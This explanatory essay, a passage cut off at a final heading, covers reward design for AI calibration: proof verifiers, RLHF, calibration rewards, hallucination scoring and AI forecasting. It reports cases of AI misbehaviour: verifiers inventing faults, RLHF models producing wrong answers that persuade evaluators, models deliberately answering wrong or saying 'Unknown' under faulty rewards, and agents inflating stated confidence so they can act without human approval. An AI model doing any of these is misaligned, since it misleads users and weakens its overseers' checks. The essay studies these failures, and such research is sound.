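A correct final answer does not guarantee a sound argument, and many mathematical problems ask for a proof rather than a number. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that grades such proofs without a reference solution. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a model write proofs for 17,503 contest problems. Mathematical experts then scored a sample, giving 1 to a rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

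The researchers trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and give it a mark. At first, they rewarded it for matching the experts' mark. If step 7 of a proof contains a fatal error, a verifier that misses it but objects to a correct step 3 can still give the proof 0 and earn the full reward. The verifier could therefore learn to invent faults, much as some critics did in debate.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second checker, which they call a meta-verifier, to assess whether the faults in a review exist and whether they justify the mark. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so the verifier could lose its reward for inventing a fault even if the mark was right. The average quality score of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks remained equally accurate. But the quality score came from the meta-verifier itself, so the verifier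 may partly have learned to raise that score without writing better reviews.

The author of the proofs had a similar weakness. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and then assess it, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of its reward:

R = F × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × A × M)

A = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here F is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise, s is the verifier's mark for the proof, and s′ is the mark the author gives its own proof. A measures how closely the two marks match, and M is the meta-verifier's score for the author's written self-assessment.

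If the proof is fatally flawed and the author declares it perfect, s and A are both 0, so the reward is 0. If the author instead gives the proof 0 and describes the flaws correctly, the reward is 0.24. A perfect proof gets a reward of 1 if the author also assesses it correctly, but only 0.76 if the author gives it 0. Admitting failure is therefore rewarded more than bluffing, but much less than finding a proof. An author that can find and repair a fault before finishing gets a higher reward for doing so.

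The formula discourages the author from praising proofs that are probably wrong, but it still allows overconfidence about proofs that are only probably right. Suppose that proofs of a certain kind receive 1 from the verifier 60 per cent of the time and 0 the rest of the time. A averages 0.6 if the author always gives them 1, and 0.5 if it always gives them 0.5. Leaving the meta-verifier aside, the author does best to call every such proof perfect, even though four in ten receive 0. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score would favour an answer of 60 per cent, which DeepSeek's three marks don't allow.

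As the model writing the proofs improved, its errors became harder for human markers to find. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier review each proof many times and had the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. If enough of the reviews giving the lowest mark held up, the proof received that mark. If no review found a genuine fault, the proof received full marks, a score of 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This process replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its marks agreed well with expert judgement. However, if every review missed a flaw, the process would give the proof full marks and teach the next verifier to accept the same mistake.

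For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times and revised the best, for up to 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the final proofs. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its own attempt.

This is good evidence that a verifier can discourage confident errors without an answer key for each problem. This is easier in mathematics than in most fields, because everything needed to judge a proof is on the page. A forecast or medical claim may be false even if a reviewer reads it just as carefully and finds no fault in it.

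### When approval replaces checking

A verifier that checks only superficially can make errors more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer to a programming problem or a question about a long text was right.

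RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on programming. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but training rewarded persuasive wrong answers and so made them more common.

Wen and colleagues then replaced the reward with a perfect one, given only for right answers and programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure". Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had similar trouble with solutions from a model rewarded only for right answers. Although rewarding approval can produce wrong answers that people accept, rewarding only correctness can produce right answers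 that they can't confirm.

The evaluators had little time, which may explain some of the errors they missed, but haste is not the only cause. In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, a model judge's approval also kept rising after the author's accuracy had begun to fall, and adding a critic largely prevented this. That result supports Wen and colleagues' warning, though it suggests that the harm depends on how the judge reaches its verdict.

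### Research proposals and expert taste

AI safety research often has no known answers to check proposals against. A plan for detecting deception in future AI systems may look sensible to everyone and still fail, and the systems needed to test it don't exist yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore tested whether models could predict which research proposals experienced researchers prefer.

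Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. This took them about ten minutes per proposal, six alone and four in discussion.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards they agreed 49 per cent of the time, so discussion did not increase agreement overall. But when a researcher was highly confident in a judgement after the discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed with it 68 per cent of the time.

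Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident judgements. They kept only pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, and used no proposal in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and the right answer for each is the preference of the researcher who scored it. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with that preference 77 per cent of the time. On the 50 pairs where they could compare researchers directly, agreement was 83 per cent.

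The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the expert's favourite 60 per cent of the time. The others scored between about 41 per cent and the mid-fifties, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

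The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway, which caused some of their errors. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points.

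Models do much better at safety research when they can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten faults in other models, including deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks already existed for such faults, so the agents could try an idea, see the score and try again. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The agents had the advantage of repeated testing, so these figures don't show that their first ideas were better.

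An agent that only has to raise a score may raise it without fixing the fault. Chen and colleagues checked for this by testing the best methods on benchmarks the agents had not seen, on simulated conversations and on larger models, and the methods still worked.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) also found that models can design experiments well when they get results back. A model chose experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). TasteVal and TASTE use different tasks and models, so the gap between their results can't be due to feedback alone. Still, a researcher who picks a poor experiment in TasteVal can see that from the result and choose a better one, whereas a model in TASTE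 has to judge a plan before anyone has tried it.

### What expert agreement can stand for

If a model agreed with experts as often as they agree with one another, it could take over some of the commenting on drafts. Agreement can also help remove plain mistakes. When Baig and colleagues studied the researchers' discussions, they traced 17 per cent of the disagreements to somebody misreading the proposal and 9 per cent to somebody not knowing about earlier work, both of which another reader can correct.

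However, 23 per cent came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21 per cent from different views of a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. Discussion may bring researchers closer to agreement on these points without making them right. Kahneman and Klein would trust expert intuition only where experts have reliable cues and quick, clear feedback. Researchers planning for AI systems that nobody has built have little of either.

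A larger set of expert opinions would not remove this difficulty. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. Chance matters less with that many proposals than with 92 pairs. But if reviewers tend to overlook the same kind of flaw, a model can score well by missing it too and will lose marks for detecting it.

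In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that if AI agents take over safety research, people could come to believe that a dangerous AI system is safe even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the research. Training the agents to win expert approval could make this more likely, because it would reward errors that experts miss as well as sound work that they recognise. A rising approval rate would not show which of the two had increased.

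## Rewards that charge for misplaced confidence

Even a verifier that never makes a mistake can encourage confident errors if it marks answers only as right or wrong. A lucky guess then scores as well as real knowledge, and a wrong answer scores no worse than an admission of ignorance.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame this kind of marking for much of the false information that language models still state confidently. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

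Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of guessing a date correctly. If a right answer earns 1 mark and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.1 marks on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess never scores lower than "I don't know", however unlikely it is to be right. Developers who choose models by their marks will therefore tend to choose ones that guess when unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave to a fair answer containing made-up information.

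Their later paper in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

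More knowledge won't remove the problem entirely, because some facts appear too rarely in the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of birthdays appear there only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to decline those questions, but only if that training rewards declining more than guessing.

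### Negative marking

An examiner can make bluffing unprofitable by subtracting marks for wrong answers. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and L the penalty if it is wrong. The answer is worth p − (1 − p) × L marks on average, and "I don't know" is worth 0, so answering pays only when:

p > L / (1 + L)

If the examiner wants models to answer only when their confidence is above some threshold t, then L / (1 + L) must equal t. Solving for L gives the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose:

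L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 marks, for a wrong answer. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right then gains 0.2 marks on average by answering, while a model with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 mark, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 9.

The American SAT once used negative marking. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and decline to answer when it is high. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

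Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the same method raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models also improved. The marking scheme can therefore determine whether a developer has any reason to adopt a method that makes a model more reliable.

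A threshold still treats a model that is 76 per cent sure the same as one that is 99 per cent sure. The reward has to depend on stated confidence to discourage the second model from exaggerating.

### A reward for an honest number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence with each answer and use that number in its training. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is:

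R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score for that one answer, so the model gets one point for a right answer and loses the square of the gap between its confidence and the result.

If a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right and states a confidence of 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and loses 0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and loses 1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20. Stating 0.2 also averages 0.20, so understating confidence by 0.4 lowers the average reward as much as overstating it by 0.4.

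The general formula shows why honesty is always best. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as:

p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence appears only in the second term, which is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

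Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They trained another version on mathematics, then tested both on similar questions and on unfamiliar sets, including trivia and graduate-level science.

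To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, so 0.37 means stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average.

| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions |
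|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On questions similar to those in training, RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the ordinary reward left the model worse calibrated than before training, while RLCR cut calibration error by almost half.

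The reward affected calibration much more than the instructions did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The RLCR model was right 62 per cent of the time, so it could have achieved an error even lower than 0.03 by giving every answer a confidence of 62 per cent. That would have produced a Brier score of about 0.235, only slightly worse than the 0.21 it scored. When a right answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the RLCR model had given the right one higher confidence about 69 per cent of the time, while the model with the ordinary reward did no better than chance. A user can therefore learn something from the stated confidence, but it is far from a reliable guide to which answers are wrong.

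### When a deliberate mistake pays

Some proper scoring rules fail in this role. The logarithmic rule adds the natural logarithm of q to the reward if the answer is right, and the logarithm of 1 − q if it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore grows without limit as the model's confidence, q, approaches 1.

Suppose a developer combines this rule with 1 mark for a right answer. A model that has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and honestly says so, can expect:

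0.6 + 0.6 × ln(0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.4) ≈ −0.07

The model can do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence close to zero, because its confidence is then accurate and its reward is about 0. Under RLCR this also earns about 0, but an honest attempt earns p² on average, where p is the model's chance of being right, so the honest attempt does better whenever p is above 0.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) works out which rewards avoid this trap. Higher stated confidence should raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one, and reporting confidence honestly should earn the most on average. An honest model's average reward must also rise with its chance of being right. The logarithmic reward meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because an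 honest attempt earns less on average than a deliberate mistake when the chance of being right is below about 65 per cent.

Limiting the penalty does not guarantee safety either. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty in RLCR, a model gets more reward on average by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance of being right is below 50 per cent. To prevent this, the penalty must stay small enough relative to the reward for a right answer.

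Tan and colleagues confirmed this by training a small Qwen model under each reward. On the hardest questions in their version of HotpotQA, accuracy was 21.0 per cent with right-or-wrong marking, 20.3 per cent with the RLCR reward, 9.6 per cent with the doubled Brier penalty and 2.0 per cent with the logarithmic one. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy almost to zero, even on the easier ones, about half of which the model could learn to solve under other rewards. By the end of training, the model sometimes responded to problems within its reach with just "Unknown" and a confidence of 0, a response better suited to questions nobody can settle.

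Tan and colleagues also prove that the RLCR reward and Kalai and colleagues' penalty belong to one family. Suppose an exam asks the same question at every threshold from 0 to 1, and a model that states a confidence of q answers every version with a threshold below q. If the examiner weights the version with threshold t by 2(1 − t) and adds up the marks, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², which are exactly the RLCR rewards.

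A developer can change the weights to suit the use. Putting more weight on high thresholds penalises highly confident errors more heavily, and it made models less overconfident in most of Tan and colleagues' experiments. This might suit a model that gives medical advice, where a confident mistake does more harm than unnecessary hesitation.

### When confidence buys autonomy

In these experiments, stated confidence affects only the model's score. In practice, it may also determine whether an AI agent can act without asking anyone. A company might let a coding agent make a change by itself if the agent reports at least 90 per cent confidence, and send all other changes to an engineer.

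In May 2026 Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, argued that such arrangements undermine calibration. Suppose the agent's true chance of success is 70 per cent. Reporting 90 per cent instead costs it (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.04, in its average Brier score. If training also rewards the agent for completing tasks, and it earns that reward only when the company lets it act, the exaggeration pays as soon as the reward is worth more than 0.04. In their notation, the agent gains by exaggerating whenever:

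w_A × R > w_C × (r − p)²

Here R is the reward for the task, r is the approval threshold and p is the true chance of success. The weights w_A and w_C measure how much autonomy and calibration count in training.

The trilemma in the title is that no agent can always choose the most helpful action, always report its true chance of success and always act without approval. The proof assumes that the most helpful action's chance of success sometimes falls below the threshold for acting without approval, and the result then follows almost directly from the definitions. If the threshold is 90 per cent, an honest agent that reports 70 per cent will need approval, which is what a company that set the threshold would want.

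The finding about incentives is more useful, but it depends on approval bringing a reward. If w_A is zero, only the Brier score remains, and honest reporting is again the best strategy. A developer can therefore avoid the problem by not rewarding the agent for getting permission. This may be difficult in practice, because agents earn rewards for finishing tasks and have to get permission first.

The trilemma also assumes strict calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches the true chance of success on every task. Ordinary tests compare averages over groups of answers, and Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility disappears under this looser definition. Suppose an agent has a 95 per cent chance of success on half its tasks and a 75 per cent chance on the other half. If it reports 85 per cent for all of them, it passes the usual test. With an approval threshold of 80 per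 cent, it also gets approval for every task, including the half that the company wanted to stop. Lovén and colleagues rightly reply that such a report is useless for deciding about any particular task, and the same objection applies to a low calibration error in the RLCR experiments.

Their experiment covers 540 combinations of settings and supports all five of their predictions, and they repeated it with two more families of open models. However, it picks the best-scoring output from several, so it shows that selection favours inflated confidence when autonomy is rewarded, but not how readily a model would learn to inflate its confidence during training.

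Detecting inflated confidence requires a record of outcomes. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of outcomes needed generally grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so halving the exaggeration quadruples the number needed. In a field with weak feedback, an agent could overstate its confidence by a few points for years before anyone had enough evidence to notice.

### A leaderboard that subtracts marks

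Once a model is on the market, its score can affect its developer's reputation. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a public ranking of the kind Kalai and colleagues want. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software. It adds marks for right answers, subtracts as many for wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

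When the ranking appeared in November 2025, only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. The true improvement is probably larger, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

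Claude Fable 5.2 also has the highest accuracy, 79 per cent. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its scale implies, the model answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and failed to give a full answer to about 9 per cent. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time, so its lead seems to come more from its accuracy than from admitting when it doesn't know the answer.

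Artificial Analysis publishes that last measure separately as a hallucination rate, and different models lead on it. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models share first place with 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8 per cent. A model can do well on this measure by declining to answer nearly every question, so the overall score also has to reward right answers.

There is little sign that developers cheat by training models on the published questions, since 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. But the ranking isn't proof that concern for reputation made developers reduce bluffing, because models that simply know more also score higher. Models also don't have to state their confidence, so a hesitant wrong answer lowers the score as much as an emphatic one.

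### Whether calibration carries over

All of these rewards and rankings need an answer key. In a field with weak feedback, a developer can only train a model on questions with known answers and hope that it stays calibrated elsewhere.

Tests on unfamiliar questions give some grounds for this hope. Damani and colleagues' model was never rewarded for calibration on trivia or science, but it was much better calibrated there than a model trained with the ordinary reward. Even so, its calibration error rose from 3 points on familiar questions to 21 on unfamiliar ones, and Damani and colleagues accept that the error on unfamiliar questions often remains high. When the model gave several different answers to the same question, only one of which could be right, its confidence in them also often added up to more than 100 per cent.

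*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026) tried to reduce it by asking the model for a second number, its confidence in its own reasoning. If the answer is right, the model loses reward for any gap between the two numbers. If the answer is wrong, the model loses reward for having been confident in its reasoning. Lee and Lee trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on unfamiliar questions. The calibration error was 0.48 with the ordinary reward, 0.22 with RLCR and 0.17 with RL-ARC. Accuracy was slightly higher with RL-ARC than with RLCR.

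Some of this gain may come from a general push towards caution. With the two extra penalties, a model no longer gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would maximise its average reward by stating about 48 per cent. This caution helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

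Lee and Lee's results also show that training for calibration sometimes reduces accuracy more than Damani and colleagues found. A Llama model's accuracy on mathematics was 59.5 per cent with the ordinary reward, 52.1 per cent with RLCR and 56.7 per cent with RL-ARC.

Another extension of RLCR suits questions that the evidence cannot settle. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list several answers and state its confidence in each. Given a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, it put tuberculosis at 40 per cent and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30 per cent each. A doctor could use such a list to decide which tests to order. But the training still compared every diagnosis with a list of accepted ones, and the model's first answer was right 43 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for a model trained to give only one answer.

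None of these studies tests calibration on claims whose truth was unknown when the model answered. Their unfamiliar questions covered new subjects, but they came from other published sets with short, settled answers. A prediction about a new economic policy involves a different kind of uncertainty, because the answer does not exist yet and the model's training may contain nothing similar. Later events can settle some predictions. For claims that no event will settle, a developer could not tell whether the model's stated confidence was off by 3 points or by 21, because measuring the error requires knowing the answers.

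## Forecasts scored by events and by markets

Nobody can check a forecast of next month's inflation rate when it is made, but anyone can score it once the rate is published. Forecasts therefore fall between exam questions, whose answers somebody already knows, and claims that nobody will ever settle.

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when forecasters submit their predictions. A program generates half of each round's 500 questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 30 cents for a contract that would pay $1 suggests that the event has about a 30 per cent chance of happening.

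According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the organisers fix the questions ten days before forecasts are due and show forecasters each market's price on that day. Forecasters submit probabilities, which the organisers score once the events are settled. A missing forecast counts as 50 per cent.

Training a model this way would mean waiting weeks or months for each reward, so researchers often use questions that have already been settled and have the model forecast as if from an earlier date. This is faster, but the outcome can leak. The model may have read about the event during training, or a search may return an article published after the supposed date of the forecast. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) guarded against the first leak by using only forecast dates and outcomes later than the model's release. To prevent the second, they blocked prediction-market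 sites, removed material dated after the forecast and had another model check what was left.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose researchers collect settled questions in June, and one of them asks whether a minister will resign by December. That question can be settled by June only if she has already resigned, so a model could learn to answer "yes" to questions with distant deadlines.

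### Training on settled questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) avoided this by testing only on questions whose scheduled deadline had passed. They trained a 14-billion-parameter open model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and later added 100,000 that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. The model reasoned about the question and stated a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. It saw the questions in date order, and each only once because a second pass would have let it memorise the outcomes.

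The researchers then tested it on 1,265 later questions. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 1, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, which was probably far larger, and closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. Its forecasts also contained some information that the market lacked. In a simulation, betting on every question at market prices made a profit of $52 on stakes of $433. Almost all the profit came from questions with market probabilities of 40 to 60 per cent.

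An early version of the model was very overconfident, even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. About 39 per cent of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. The cause was a step in GRPO, a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. That step divides the differences in reward by their spread.

Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and the model answers 0.9 in one attempt and 1.0 in another. If the event happens, 1.0 scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, 1.0 scores worse by 0.19. The rare loss is large enough that the honest answer, 0.9, scores better on average. Dividing by the spread of the scores makes the two differences equal, so 1.0 scores better nine times out of ten with no larger loss to offset this. Without the division, only 7.9 per cent of forecasts were in the extreme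 tenths.

Mantic, a forecasting company, also left out the division when it trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. On this scale, always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research and tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

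Afifi and colleagues went further and let the model search for itself during training, on 2,113 questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its Brier score of 0.254 narrowly beat the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5. But both models would have done slightly better by answering 50 per cent every time. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those whose market price indicated they were nearly settled. The market price, which the researchers hid from the models, scored 0.189.

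### Rewards that arrive before the event

A single outcome is also a noisy reward, because a careless forecast can turn out right and a careful one wrong. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by AI agents to forecast 30 events. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them.

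They therefore trained a model without using outcomes. A second model scored each stage of the work on its searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and record-keeping. Any stage that included an invented fact scored −1, regardless of the quality of the rest. On 126 Polymarket questions, this training improved the Brier score from 0.162 to 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the human benchmark.

Chai and colleagues' method is a form of process accountability, which did worse than outcome accountability when Chang and colleagues compared the two in human forecasters. Chai and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include the same model trained on outcomes, so it can't show whether the same is true of models. The method is promising where feedback is weak, because training doesn't have to wait for events. But Chai and colleagues still needed outcomes to check whether their scoring rewarded good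 habits or just work that looked careful.

A model can also be trained to match market prices. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learn better from prices in busy markets than from final outcomes, which depend partly on chance. Prices are available immediately, but the model will also learn the market's mistakes.

### Models against skilled human forecasters

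The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that are settled within months. Metaculus, a forecasting site, matches a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots. The professionals won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 they won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935), according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate competition, the Metaculus Cup, in August. De Neufville works with a company that enters such contests.

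ForecastBench provides similar evidence. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on adjusting for differences in question difficulty. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

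It is also unclear how much the models' forecasts depend on the market prices they are given. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *Not So Fast* that an AI system anchored to markets will repeat the markets' overreactions. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards an end to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

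Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market prices the organisers provided. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once he allowed for the number of tests. On an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, the benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. The superforecasters and the best AI system, from the company Cassi, came closest to showing a real advantage over the market.

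In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), all 12 models tested also did worse than past market prices, even though access to research tools improved each model's forecasts. So even if models forecast as well as skilled people, that doesn't mean they can replace the crowd's forecasts.

### Paying for corrections

A scoring rule rewards each forecaster for the accuracy of her own forecast, so someone who copies a good forecast earns as much as the person who worked it out. A market instead rewards traders for improving on the current price, so anyone who corrects a confident error in that price can expect a profit.

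The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule makes this explicit. A trader may move the price of a contract, which stands for the probability of an event, from an old value to a new one. Once the event is settled, an automated market maker pays her:

b × ln(new / old) if the event happens

b × ln((1 − new) / (1 − old)) if it does not

A negative result means that she pays the market maker. The constant b sets the size of the stakes.

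Suppose b is $100, and the price of a contract on a law passing starts at 50 per cent. Ann raises it to 90 per cent. Bob has good evidence that the true chance is 60 per cent, so he lowers the price to match.

| | Law passes | Law fails | Average if the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (50% to 90%) | +$58.78 | −$160.94 | −$29.11 |
| Bob (90% to 60%) | −$40.55 | +$138.63 | +$31.12 |
| Both together | +$18.23 | −$22.31 | +$2.01 |

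Ann's overconfidence costs her about $29 on average and gives Bob a reason to correct it. The last row shows what a single trader would have received for moving the price straight from 50 to 60 per cent. The market maker therefore pays only for the overall improvement, however many traders contribute to it, and can never lose more than $69.31 on this contract.

A market's ability to correct a wrong forecast depends on somebody having better evidence and enough money to act on it. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

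Long delays weaken the incentive further. If the law's effects won't be settled until 2060, Bob has to wait until then for his $138.63. In a market where he can sell sooner, he profits if other traders adopt his view, whether or not it is true.

### Predicting what a person will come to believe

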